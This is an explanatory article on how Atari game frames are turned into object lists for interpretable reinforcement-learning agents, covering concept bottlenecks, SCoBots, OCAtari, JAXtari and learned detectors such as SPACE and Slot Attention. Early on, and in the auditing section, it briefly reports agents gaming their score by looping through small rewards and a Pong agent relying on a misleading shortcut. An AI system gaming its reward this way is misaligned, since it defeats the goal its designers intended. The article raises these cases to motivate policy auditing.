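# Object extraction for interpretable Atari agents: how game frames become object lists, and what checking the rules can show

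## Why agents are given lists of objects

In object extraction, a program turns a picture into a list of the things in it, each with a kind, a position and a size. Researchers who study game-playing programs use it mainly to make the programs' decisions readable. A rule such as "if the ball is below the paddle, move down" refers to a ball and a paddle, but a raw image contains only coloured dots. Most of this research uses games for the Atari 2600, a home video console from 1977, and much of it comes from one group at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

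The agents here are programs that learn to play by reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the function from states to actions, to collect as much reward as possible. An episode is one playthrough, from reset to the end of the game.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned the Atari console into a standard testbed for such agents. The software, known as ALE, is built around an emulator, a program that imitates the console's hardware. ALE gives the agent a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, accepts any of 18 joystick inputs and typically uses the change in the game's score as the reward. The console has 128 bytes of working memory. Game companies wrote the games for human players, so researchers could not shape the tasks to suit their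 own methods.

A high score is weak evidence of what an agent has learned. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that in some games an agent can maximise its score by looping through small rewards while ignoring what a human player would call the goal. The original ALE was also fully deterministic, so an agent could do well by memorising a good sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues added "sticky actions", which sometimes repeat the previous action at random, to prevent this. Agents can still loop through small rewards, which is one reason to inspect the policy itself.

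### Why pixel policies are hard to read

The best-known Atari agents use a neural network to map pixels to actions. Deep Q-Networks (DQN), published in 2015, was the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large fraction of the games. It passes the image through three convolutional layers, which detect local visual patterns, and one further layer before estimating the value of each action. The input is usually a stack of four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame does not show which way anything is moving. The network therefore takes in 28,224 numbers and computes many more internally. None of these numbers is labelled, and there may or may not be a combination of them that tracks the ball.

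Researchers have tried to use saliency maps, heat maps of the image regions that most affect the output, to explain such networks after training. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested one popular explanation in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A gap, or tunnel, through the wall of bricks lets the ball reach the valuable top rows. Saliency maps light up around the gap, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If the agent had a general notion of a tunnel, the bright region should have moved with the gap when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, but it did not.

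Tests like this were rare. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and only three of the claims had further experimental support. The survey is several years old, and practice may have improved. But the difficulty comes from the method itself, because a saliency map shows where the network is sensitive and the viewer has to supply both the concept ("tunnel") and the reason ("aiming").

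### Concept bottleneck models

An alternative is to build the model so that the units in its middle layer have names from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave this older idea its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model computes its prediction as ŷ = f(g(x)), where g maps an image x to a short list of human-named quantities, called concepts, and f maps those concepts to the prediction. The concepts form a "bottleneck" because f receives no other information about the image.

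The two tasks were grading arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and identifying 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. On the x-rays, the better versions had an error of about 0.42 on a four-level scale, against 0.44 for a standard network. On the birds, the best version had an error rate of 19.9%, against 17.5% for the standard network.

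The design makes intervention possible. A radiologist who sees that the model has labelled an image artefact as a bone spur can overwrite that one value and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this with the dataset's annotations, and correcting just two concepts cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes the same two-stage structure, with a set of concept detectors followed by a "front-end model" that receives only their output.

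All of this assumes that the value labelled "bone spur" tracks bone spurs, which has to be checked. Koh and colleagues acknowledged this assumption. In one control experiment, they trained f and g jointly and gave too little weight to getting the concepts right. Replacing the model's concept values with the true ones then made its predictions slightly worse, because f had learned to work with something other than the named concepts. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image.

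### From a frame to an action in three steps

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, brought the bottleneck to reinforcement learning. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, have two bottlenecks in a row, because properties of single objects are seldom enough to play a game. That the ball is at height 120 matters only in relation to the height of the paddle. The agent therefore computes its action in three steps:

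s_t → Ω_t → Γ_t → a_t, or equivalently a_t = ρ(μ(ω(s_t)))

Here s_t stands for the most recent frames at time t. The object extractor, ω, turns them into the object list Ω_t. The relation extractor, μ, applies functions that a person chose in advance, such as distance and speed, to produce the list of numbers Γ_t. The action selector, ρ, maps those numbers to the action a_t. In SCoBots, ρ begins as a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers then distil the network by training a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no comparisons that people can read, to imitate it.

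The example below is a single frame of Pong, which is table tennis seen from above. The agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down, and the console controls the left-hand one, called the enemy. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels high. The coordinates are invented and give the centre of each object, with y counted downward from the top of the screen.

| Object in Ω_t | Position now (x, y) | Position one step earlier |
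|---|---|---|
| Player | (140, 96) | (140, 96) |
| Ball | (96, 120) | (92, 116) |
| Enemy | (16, 118) | (16, 115) |

The extractor ω only has to produce this table. A full list would also give sizes and colours and include the two score displays, unless someone had filtered them out.

Next, μ computes relations. The vertical distance from player to ball is 120 − 96 = 24 pixels, and the horizontal distance is 96 − 140 = −44, so the ball is below and to the left of the player. The straight-line distance is √(44² + 24²), or about 50. Subtracting the ball's earlier position from its current one gives a velocity of (4, 4), so it is moving right and down. The vertical distance from player to enemy is 118 − 96 = 22. These numbers make up Γ_t.

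Suppose ρ is a small decision tree. It moves the paddle down if the vertical distance to the ball is more than 8 pixels (half a paddle), moves it up if the distance is less than −8, and otherwise keeps it still. Here the distance is 24, so the action a_t is "down". A reader can follow that decision and work out what the agent would do if the ball were somewhere else.

The three parts need not be trained together. Delfosse and colleagues treat this as an advantage, since each part is easier to optimise by itself. Separate training also avoids the danger in Koh and colleagues' joint training, where optimising for the right final answer can distort the concepts. Because μ consists of handwritten formulas, a distance in Γ_t is always calculated by subtraction, but the formulas don't guarantee that the object list is accurate. In their experiments, Delfosse and colleagues took the lists from OCAtari,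 which computes them from the emulator's memory, instead of training an extractor. They call OCAtari "quasi-perfect" and include their reliance on it among the work's limitations.

### Earlier object-based agents

The idea of giving agents objects predates deep reinforcement learning and was first meant to speed up learning. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a task as states, actions, transitions and rewards. In an object-oriented MDP, a state is a collection of objects. Each object belongs to a class and has attributes, and the effect of an action depends on which relations hold between objects.

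Diuk and colleagues' main example is a taxi that collects and delivers a passenger on a small grid. One relation, touchN(taxi, wall), is true when a wall lies directly north of the taxi. Once the agent has learned that driving north does nothing when this relation holds, it can apply that rule to every wall on the map. On a 5 × 5 grid, their algorithm needed 529 steps to learn the best policy, against 1,676 for a comparison method that described the state by separate variables. On a 10 × 10 grid, the figures were 821 and 19,866. They also tried the Atari game Pitfall!, where they used clusters of colour to find objects, and their agent learned to cross the first screen after 494 actions. The method only handled games without randomness, and the object finder was a simple heuristic.

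A general object finder proved much harder to build. Bellemare and colleagues tested five input encodings when they introduced the ALE. One of them, DISCO, subtracted the background from each frame and sorted what was left into classes of object. It did worst of the five. BASS, which generally did best, only recorded the colours present in each region of the screen. DISCO was significantly better than BASS on 5 games and significantly worse on 48. It performed reasonably on the games used to tune it but worse on unseen ones.

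*Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gave the approach roughly its present form, and readability was now an explicit aim. Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan argued that it is hard to extract a chain of reasons a person could follow from a deep network. They proposed a neural "back end" that turns pixels into symbols and a symbolic "front end" that chooses actions. Their prototype learned to detect objects from 5,000 random images, tracked them from frame to frame and recorded their positions relative to one another. For each pair of object types, it kept a table of how good each action was. If the agent moved up towards a rewarding cross, a person could find the table entry responsible.

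The test game had three simple shapes on a plain background, with crosses to collect and circles to avoid. When the shapes appeared in random places, about 70% of the objects the prototype collected were crosses, while DQN was still near 50%, the level expected by chance, after 1,000 rounds of training. On a fixed layout, DQN reached 100% and the prototype stayed at about 70%. Garnelo and colleagues acknowledged that this was a toy problem, and they set several thresholds in the object detector by hand.

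An object list does not guarantee better play. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 13 Atari games and scored them on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. A transformer network that received clean object lists, with positions measured from a fixed corner of the screen, scored 0.54, while an agent that saw only pixels scored 0.69. The same transformer scored 1.10 when positions were measured from a key object, usually the player's own figure. The benefit for play therefore depends heavily on how the list describes the objects, and a more dependable reason to use a list is that people can read it.

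### What an audit should deliver

Auditing a policy means reading or testing it to learn why it acts as it does and whether it will act well elsewhere. Learning why it acts as it does looks easy when ρ is readable. Delfosse and colleagues show a SCoBot steering right in Skiing, and the path through its tree shows that it does so because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left-hand flag is greater than 15 pixels. That distance is a sensible thing for a skier to react to. Reading a policy can also reveal a reason that is not sensible, as in Pong, where an agent was following the enemy's paddle more than the ball.

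The second part also requires a prediction. If ρ depends on the ball and not on the enemy, the agent should keep playing well when the enemy behaves differently, and a modified version of the game can test this. An audit should also locate faults. In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) argue that an explicit object list is necessary for telling whether an agent plays badly because it missed an object, mistook one object for another or reasoned poorly from a correct list. These faults need different remedies because only the last is in ρ.

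Reading ρ shows how the numbers in Γ_t lead to actions. This explains the agent's behaviour in the game only as far as ω and μ are accurate, leave out nothing important and produce quantities that match their labels. Two questions remain open: how often ω and μ meet these conditions, and what a reader can still conclude when they do not.

The Pong frame shows why the tree alone cannot settle this. If ω misplaces the ball by 30 pixels and reports a height of 90, the vertical distance becomes −6 and the paddle stays where it is, although the rule is as sound as before. The ball can also be missing from the frame, because Atari games often draw an object only on every other frame. If the program fills the gap with zeros, the distance is −96 and the paddle moves up, away from the ball. If ω labels the enemy's paddle "Ball", the distance is 22 instead of 24, and the agent moves down, as it should.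 Because the enemy follows the ball, the agent may keep playing well for a long time, and everyone who reads the tree will believe that the agent is using the ball's position.

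## Reading objects from the emulator

The most accurate object lists for Atari games come from programs that can read the game's memory instead of the picture. To draw a ball in the right place, a game has to store the ball's position, usually in the console's 128 bytes of working memory. The emulator lets other programs read those bytes after every frame. A program written to read the byte that holds the ball's position can therefore fill in the object list without any learned perception.

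Researchers gave agents the emulator's memory as raw input long before they extracted objects from it. Bellemare and colleagues gave one of their early agents all 1,024 bits, plus the logical AND of every pair of bits, which adds 1024 × 1023 / 2 = 523,776 features. They noted that memory has an advantage over the screen because it is Markovian, meaning that its present contents, unlike a single image, are enough to determine what can happen next. Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016), in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, fed the bytes to a deep Q-learning network, instead of the screen or together with it. Neither approach made the agents easier to interpret, because "byte 49", like a single pixel, has no obvious meaning to a person.

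### Why labelled bytes are not yet objects

The Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI) named some of the RAM bytes. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) built it for *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* to test neural networks that had learned to summarise game frames without labels. They tested whether a simple linear classifier could recover facts such as the player's position from a network's summary. This required the true positions, which ALE does not report, so they consulted commented disassemblies, in which other people had turned a game's machine code back into instructions and explained what each part does. They identified and verified important variables for 22 games, including the coordinates of the player's figure, the positions of other objects, scores and lives.

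AtariARI returns a dictionary of names and numbers. In a Ms. Pac-Man example from Mila, the Montreal research institute that hosts the code, the entry "enemy_sue_x" has the value 88. This entry gives the horizontal position of Sue, one of the ghosts, but not her width or height. The value is the number the game stores in the corresponding byte, which may or may not be a pixel coordinate.

Game programmers had to fit the game's state into 128 bytes of RAM, so they stored positions in whatever form was convenient and sometimes packed several facts into one byte. In Kangaroo, for example, the byte for the kangaroo's vertical position is not in pixels. If a program subtracts that byte from a piece of fruit's vertical position in pixels, the result has no clear meaning, but a rule that uses it as "vertical distance to fruit" would still look sensible to a reader. The table gives three examples,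 with invented values, of encodings a program may have to undo.

| What the game stores | Raw value | Decoding | Entry in the object list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A position with an offset | 170 | Subtract 50 | x = 120 |
| A height in coarse steps | 12 | Multiply by 8 and add 4 | y = 100 |
| A bitmap of eight bricks | 176 (10110000 in binary) | Read each bit as "present" or "absent" | Bricks 1, 3 and 4 |

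Some things on the screen are not in memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kangaroo's ladders never move and that the game does not store their positions in memory. Anyone who wants ladders in the object list has to get their positions another way, for example by measuring them once and typing them in. A few cartridges also carried extra memory, outside the console's 128 bytes.

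### Vision extraction

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues built OCAtari, which supplies the SCoBots' object lists, to return whole objects. It gives each object's class, position, width, height and colour, and tracks how far the object has moved. A setting adds or removes the score and lives displays. OCAtari offers two extraction methods, both handwritten for each game.

Vision extraction works on the finished picture. Atari games draw most things in a few fixed colours, so colour alone identifies many objects. The programmer lists the exact colour of each kind of object. For each colour, the program keeps the matching pixels, groups the ones that belong together and puts a box around each group.

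Filtering by colour is not quite enough in Pong, because the enemy's paddle and the enemy's score are the same orange and the filter returns both. But the score is always at the top of the screen and the paddle always moves below it, so the programmer can restrict each search to the right region. A rule about where an object can be is called a position prior.

The method can only find what is visible in the frame. If the game draws the ball only on alternate frames, the ball is missing from the list on the others. If one object passes in front of another, the box around the hidden one shrinks or disappears. Two objects of the same colour may merge into one when they touch.

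### RAM extraction

RAM extraction reads the memory instead, and most of the work is finding out what the bytes mean. OCAtari's documentation lists scripts for this reverse engineering, such as "Find Correlation", "Causative RAM" and "Alter RAM while playing", which correspond roughly to the first two steps below.

The developers first record a game, saving all 128 bytes for each frame together with the positions of objects they have tracked on the screen. They then calculate how strongly each byte correlates with each position. An ordinary correlation works here because offsets and scales do not affect its strength. If the ball's position is x = a·b + c, where b is the byte and a and c are constants with a ≠ 0, the correlation between x and b is exactly 1 or −1. Bitmaps are harder to find this way. Removing one brick can lower the byte by as little as 1 or as much as 128, depending on which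 bit represents the brick, so the byte's value is a poor guide to the number of bricks left.

A byte that correlates strongly with an object's position may also be the wrong one. In Pong, the enemy's paddle follows the ball, so the byte for the paddle's height also correlates with the ball's height. To tell which byte is which, the developers write a new value into a candidate byte while the game is running and watch the screen. If the ball jumps, that byte stores the ball's height. ALE has had a function for writing to memory since version 0.7.0 in 2021, according to the *ALE Release Notes* (2026) from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software.

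In the last step, decoding, the developers write a function for each game that removes offsets, unpacks bitmaps and assigns sizes, so that the finished list has the same form as the one from vision extraction. Only this function runs when an agent plays.

RAM extraction handles blinking objects well. The game must store the ball's position even on frames where it doesn't draw the ball, so the ball stays in the list. Objects hidden behind others also stay in the list, although the agent may then react to something no human player could see. RAM extraction is also about 50 times as fast as vision extraction, which is unsurprising because a frame has 33,600 pixels and the memory has 128 bytes. This speed matters a great deal when an agent trains for tens of millions of frames.

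### How accurate the lists are

To measure a detector, researchers compare its list with a reference list and pair up the objects that match. Let TP (true positives) be the number of matched pairs, FP (false positives) the number of objects that appear only in the detector's list, and FN (false negatives) the number that appear only in the reference. Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

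F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision falls when the detector reports objects that are not in the reference, and recall falls when it misses objects that are in the reference. F1 is high only when both are high. Suppose the reference has 10 objects, the detector reports 11, and 9 of them match. Precision is 9/11, or 0.82, recall is 9/10, or 0.9, and F1 is 18/21, or 0.86.

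Another measure, intersection over union (IoU), is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If a detector finds a paddle 4 pixels wide and 16 high but places it 4 pixels too low, the overlap is 48 square pixels and the total area is 80, so the IoU is 0.6.

To test OCAtari, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues had agents play the games, took 500 frames from each agent and ran both extraction methods on them. They counted two objects as a match if their positions were within 5 pixels of each other. On seven games, the mean F1 was about 94 out of 100.

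The 5-pixel margin is more lenient for small objects than for large ones. Pong's ball is 2 pixels wide and 4 high. If the two methods place it 4 pixels apart horizontally, their boxes do not overlap, so the IoU is zero, but the pair still counts as a match.

More importantly, the 94 measures how far two handwritten programs agree, not how accurate either one is. The last form of the F1 formula gives the same result if FP and FN change places, so either list could serve as the reference. The programs are also not independent, because one group wrote both and used objects tracked on the screen to work out what the memory holds. If nobody wrote a rule for some object, it is absent from both lists and does not lower the score. But when a ball blinks, RAM extraction reports it and vision extraction does not, which lowers the score even though the RAM list is arguably better. The true accuracy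 could therefore be above or below 94. To measure it, people who had no part in writing the extractors could label a sample of frames.

*PoE-World* (2025), by a separate group, uses object lists from OCAtari, but the researchers had to repair missed objects and wrong bounding boxes before they could use the lists for Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Their system learns to predict what will happen in a game by combining many short programs written by a language model. Each program captures one regularity, such as how fast the player climbs when touching a ladder. Box errors are especially harmful to this system because many of the programs depend on whether two objects touch, and a few pixels can decide that.

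Two games are too few to estimate an error rate, and the repairs are consistent with an F1 of 94. But Pong is one of the simplest Atari games, so it would be unwise to assume that the SCoBots paper's description of OCAtari as "quasi-perfect" holds for every object in every game.

### Coverage and the order of the list

OCAtari has grown since its paper, which covered about 45 games. The package page for version 2.2.1, *Object-Centric Atari Environments* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues), lists 55 games and marks all except BeamRider as complete in the regular mode. The list in the online source code has 57 names, including Enduro and Phoenix, which the package page omits. Anyone planning to use a particular game should probably run it and look at the boxes first.

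Researchers outside Darmstadt also use these lists. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) uses them for eight games in which a language model writes a policy as ordinary code and then revises it. One stated reason for choosing object lists is that the revised code is easier to interpret.

OCAtari can also produce training data. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues used it to make the Object-centric Dataset for Atari (ODA), which pairs game frames with lists of the objects in them. Researchers can use these lists as labels to train a detector on pixels, instead of drawing boxes by hand. The detector is likely to reproduce any consistent mistake in the labels, and testing it against the same labels will not reveal the mistake.

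Even an accurate list can cause errors if its order changes. An action selector usually receives the list as a row of numbers and identifies each object by its place in the row. If three enemies occupy the first three places and the agent destroys the first, the other two may move up. A rule about "enemy 2" then applies to the object that used to be enemy 3, and the agent's behaviour may change even though nothing has happened to the remaining enemies. Early versions of OCAtari had this problem. According to its *Releases*, version 2.0 fixed these "cascading objects" by keeping a place for each object and marking it as empty when the object is gone.

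The change altered the shape of the input, so users had to retrain their agents, and some games temporarily kept the old layout. The package page has a row labelled "Slot", which appears to track the new layout. It marks 27 games as complete and 16 as available for only one of the two extraction methods, and leaves 12 blank. To interpret a published rule that mentions a numbered object, a reader therefore needs to know which version of OCAtari produced the list.

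### JAXtari: games rewritten around objects

With OCAtari, someone has to work out the objects from the game's memory or the picture. JAXtari, a newer project from the Darmstadt group, avoids this by replacing the games with 45 versions that Delfosse and colleagues rewrote by hand in JAX, a Python library for numerical programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). JAXtari contains neither an emulator nor the original game code. Its version of Pong keeps a state with named entries for the players' positions, the ball's velocity and the scores. A function computes the next state from this state and an action, and a separate program can draw the picture.

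JAXtari's object wrapper, the layer of code between the game and the agent, gives the agent the properties of objects on the screen, such as positions and velocities, as one long row of numbers. It leaves out internal variables in the game's state, such as the counters that determine when an object will reappear. Researchers can also request the picture and the object list for the same frame.

In their experiments, Delfosse and colleagues rescaled every number to between 0 and 1 and gave the agent the last four frames. A tree trained on such input would have thresholds like 0.05 instead of the 8 pixels in the tree for the Pong frame, and a reader would have to convert them back to pixels.

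With this design, the object list contains the coordinates the game itself uses, so no bytes have to be identified or decoded. The main risk is that the rewritten game differs from the original.

Delfosse and colleagues check for this in four stages. A language model first compiles a specification of each game from ALE's documentation and the original manuals. Another model then compares the specification with the code, looking for rules that the code lacks and for code that no rule explains. Next, people review the results and play the two versions side by side. Finally, the researchers train agents on both versions and compare how the agents learn.

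In Frostbite, for example, the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes, and can press a button to reverse a floe's direction, which removes one block from the igloo. The auditing model flagged that the new code removed no block once the igloo had all 15, an exception that was not in the specification. A person then played the original game and confirmed that it works the same way.

In the final stage, the researchers trained agents on 15 games with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using 10 million steps and three runs per game. Agents trained on JAXtari's pixels had learning curves similar to those of agents trained on ALE's pixels, and their final scores were of the same order of magnitude. Agents trained on JAXtari's object lists differed more. The pixel runs are the fairer test of the rewrite because they used the same kind of input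 and the same network as the ALE runs. The object-based agents used a different input and a different type of network, so their curves would probably differ from ALE's even if the rewrite were exact.

But "same order of magnitude" is a loose standard that would allow one agent to score several times as much as the other. Similar curves are also weak evidence about situations that agents seldom reach. Delfosse and colleagues do not expect a trained agent to transfer directly between the two systems, because small differences in implementation are enough to disrupt it. Likewise, if a researcher auditing a policy finds that it plays JAXtari's Pong for a good reason, the policy still needs testing on the original before anyone can say how it behaves there.

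The main practical gain is speed. JAXtari runs thousands of copies of a game at once on a single GPU. Training an agent for 100 million steps took an average of 32 minutes from pixels, with 2,048 copies, and 8 minutes from object lists, with 8,192 copies. Object lists are faster because the program can skip drawing the frames and each copy needs less memory. The paper gives the longest object-based run as 12 minutes in one place and under 17 in another. Either way, a researcher could change the object list, retrain the agent and see the result within an hour.

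How much faster Jaxtari is than ALE depends heavily on what one measures. Jaxtari's documentation advertises training "up to 16,000x faster". In the paper, pixel-based runs averaged about a fivefold speedup over two fast versions of the emulated games. Those versions ran on CPUs. In May 2026, the Farama Foundation added GPU support to ALE's own system for running many games at once, so the gap may be smaller with that version.

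The rewrite, JAXtari, covers 45 games, whereas researchers typically use 57, and each new game takes much more work than adding a layer to an existing emulator. It leaves out the switches that changed a game's mode and difficulty on the original console. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that timing, collisions and rare events may also differ slightly, partly because the two systems generate random numbers differently. They therefore do not recommend JAXtari for studies that require exact emulation, which still need an extractor to produce the object list.

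## Learning to find objects in pixels

Both of OCAtari's extraction methods need handwritten code for each game, whereas a learned extractor needs only frames. It could therefore work on games for which nobody has written that code, and it would give interpretable agents the same input as the pixel-based agents they are compared with. Most of the detection scores below date from 2020 to 2024, and current models may well do better.

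### SPACE: redrawing the frame from objects

In *SPACE*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network, without labels, to compress each frame into a description of separate objects and then redraw the frame from it. A few objects on a background take much less information to describe than thousands of separate pixels, so training it to compress frames should lead the network to find the objects.

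SPACE first lays a grid over the image, with 16 by 16 cells in later Atari experiments. Each cell can report at most one nearby object. For each cell, an encoder network computes four variables:

- z_pres: whether the cell reports an object at all
- z_where: the object's size and its position relative to the cell
- z_depth: which object is in front when two overlap
- z_what: a row of numbers that encodes the object's appearance, including its outline

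A separate part of the network describes the background as a small number of components, each with its own colours and its own share of every pixel. To redraw the frame, a decoder turns each z_what into a small picture, pastes it at the position in z_where and blends the result with the background:

p(x | fg, bg) = α · p(x | fg) + (1 − α) · Σ_k π_k · p(x | bg_k)

Here x is the frame, fg and bg are the descriptions of the foreground and background, α is the foreground's share of a pixel, and π_k is the share of background component k in what remains. Training maximises

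E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where z stands for all the variables together and q is the encoder's estimate of them. The first term is high when the redrawn frame resembles the original. The second is a penalty that grows as the description departs from the prior p(z), the designers' advance guess about how many objects there are and how large they should be. After training, a program keeps the cells where z_pres is above 0.5 and converts each z_where into a box.

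Missing a small ball barely affects the first term, which amounts to a sum of squared differences over pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and Pong's ball differs from the background by the full 1. Leaving out the ball's 8 pixels adds 8 to the error. Drawing all 33,600 pixels of the frame in a shade that is wrong by 0.015 adds 33,600 × 0.015², which is also about 8. Correcting that slight error in shade therefore improves the first term as much as finding the ball does, whereas finding a 64-pixel paddle improves it eight times as much. The penalty for reporting an object does not shrink with the object's size. The prior on box size adds another problem in games with both large and small objects. Lin and colleagues note that a small expected size can split a large object into several boxes, while a large one can make the model miss small objects.

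SPACE also fails on larger objects. Lin and colleagues had no labels for Atari, so they could only show example images, many of which looked good. In *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity*, Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues (2022) labelled frames from eight games and measured an F1 of 0.2 out of 100 for Pong's ball and paddles and 0.5 for the much larger characters in Ms. Pac-Man. Their explanation is that either half of SPACE can learn to redraw the whole scene if it has too much capacity. If the background half does so, the object half has nothing left to find.

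Whether a model treats something as an object or as background also depends partly on incidental design choices. The shields in Space Invaders and the key in Montezuma's Revenge never move, but a player needs to know about them. SPACE tended to treat them as objects, and Lin and colleagues think this is partly because they gave its background module a weak decoder.

### Learning from motion and continuity

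To improve SPACE, Delfosse and colleagues added two losses that use neighbouring frames, a scheme they call Motion and Object Continuity (MOC). It relies on the fact that, in most games, objects tend to move and rarely vanish from one frame to the next.

The motion loss needs a rough guess at where the moving objects are. For most games, a program takes the most common value of each pixel over many frames as the background. It then marks the pixels in a new frame that differ from this background by more than a threshold, and draws a box around each patch. With a hat (^) for values that come from these boxes, the loss for SPACE is

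L_M = λ_α Σ_pixels (α − α̂)² + λ_pres Σ_cells (z_pres − ẑ_pres)² + λ_where Σ_cells (z_where − ẑ_where)²

The last sum covers only cells where the network or the motion boxes indicate an object, and the three λs are fixed weights. This addresses the problem of the small ball, because a missed object now adds a full z_pres error to the loss whether it has 8 pixels or 800.

The continuity loss concerns appearance. It compares every object i in one frame with every object j in the next:

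L_OC = Σ_i Σ_j λ_ij · S(i, j)

S is the cosine similarity of the two appearance encodings, which ranges from −1 to 1. The weight λ_ij is −5 if j is both the closest and the most similar object to i, which suggests they are the same object, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the ball's encoding has a similarity of 0.9 with the ball's encoding in the next frame and 0.4 with a paddle's. The two pairs then contribute −4.5 and 0.4 to the total. Training lowers the total by making the ball's two encodings more similar to each other and less similar to the paddle's.

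The full loss is

L = L_B + (1 − λ_align) · L_M + λ_align · λ_OC · L_OC

where L_B is the original SPACE loss and λ_OC is another fixed weight. For SPACE, λ_align is close to 0 while the network's boxes disagree with the motion boxes and rises towards 1 as they come to agree. The network therefore learns where things are before it concentrates on what they look like.

On the objects that matter for play, MOC raised the average F1 over the eight games from 38 to 85. But the crude motion boxes were often better than the network trained on them. In Pong they scored 98.8 against the network's 92.8, and in Ms. Pac-Man 98.7 against 91.5. The network did better in only two games, Air Raid and Riverraid. Subtracting a fixed background was therefore a very effective way to find moving objects. The network's main advantages are that it can process a single image and that it produces an appearance encoding,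 which a later step can use to name the object.

### How the learned extractors compare with RAM extraction

In the OCAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues compare both versions of SPACE with RAM extraction on seven games. They call the version with MOC "SPOC". The F1 scores in the table are out of 100 and include objects such as score displays.

| Game | SPACE | SPOC | RAM extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
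| Boxing | 24.5 | 70.5 | 90.1 |
| Carnival | 48.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.4 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Pong | 10.7 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
| Riverraid | 45.0 | 76.6 | 95.7 |
| Space Invaders | 87.5 | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Tennis | 3.6 | 40.2 | 99.3 |
| Mean | 31.5 | 77.3 | 93.9 |

Scores vary widely between games. In Ms. Pac-Man, MOC raised the score from near-total failure to above that of RAM extraction, which loses points there for reporting ghosts that have blinked off the screen. MOC did not improve the score in Space Invaders, where SPACE already did well. The Tennis score remained poor, partly because the background changes when the players switch sides. Static displays also lowered scores, as one would expect with a method that learns from movement. When the MOC paper left them out, the score rose from 40.2 to 62.6 in Tennis and from 70.5 to 92.1 in Boxing.

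The columns are not strictly comparable. The SPACE and SPOC figures match those in the MOC paper, which counted a detection as correct if its centre lay within half the length of the true box's diagonal. That allows an error of 2.2 pixels for Pong's ball, which is 2 pixels by 4, and 8.2 pixels for a paddle of 4 by 16. The test of RAM extraction allowed 5 pixels for every object and used vision extraction as its reference. The gap between 77.3 and 93.9 is therefore only approximate, although no plausible change of rule would turn a score of 0.4 into a good one.

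F1 can also overstate how reliable an extractor is. Delfosse and colleagues measured how often SPACE with MOC found exactly the right number of relevant objects in a frame. It did so in 67% of frames in Pong, despite an F1 of 92.8, and in 11% of frames in Space Invaders, which has dozens of objects. A rule that depends on how many aliens are left would usually use the wrong count.

### Slot Attention: objects without names

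*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduces Slot Attention, which outputs a set of K slots instead of a grid. Each slot is a row of numbers that can come to represent any object in the image. A convolutional network turns the image into N feature vectors, each describing one small area. The slots start as random draws from a single distribution, and the method then divides the areas among them.

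The match between area i and slot j is M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D, where x_i is the feature vector, s_j is the slot, k and q are learned linear maps and D is the length of their outputs. The share of area i that goes to slot j is

A_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il)

The sum runs over slots, so each area's shares add up to 1 and the slots compete for the area. If an area's matches with three slots are 2, 0 and 0, the first slot gets a share of 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. A small recurrent network then updates each slot using the average of the areas, weighted by the slot's shares. After three such rounds, a decoder draws a picture and a mask from each slot and combines them into a full frame. Training also minimises the reconstruction error here, so small objects again contribute little to it.

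Unlike an entry in OCAtari's object list, a slot has no class label. To get labels, Locatello and colleagues had to train a classifier on annotated images. A slot also has no explicit x and y coordinates, so a program has to work out the position from the areas the slot won. The background takes up a slot too. The order of the slots is arbitrary, since Locatello and colleagues prove that shuffling the starting slots shuffles the output in the same way. Slot 3 may therefore hold the ball in one frame and the enemy's paddle in the next, which would make a rule about "the vertical position of slot 3" meaningless.

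Slot Attention scored 98.8 on CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated images of simple solid shapes. The score is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how well a grouping of pixels matches the true one. A random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Delfosse and colleagues measured an average of 4 on the eight Atari games, which rose to 95 with MOC. This version of ARI ignores background pixels, so a score of 95 does not guarantee tight boxes, and it is not comparable to an F1 score.

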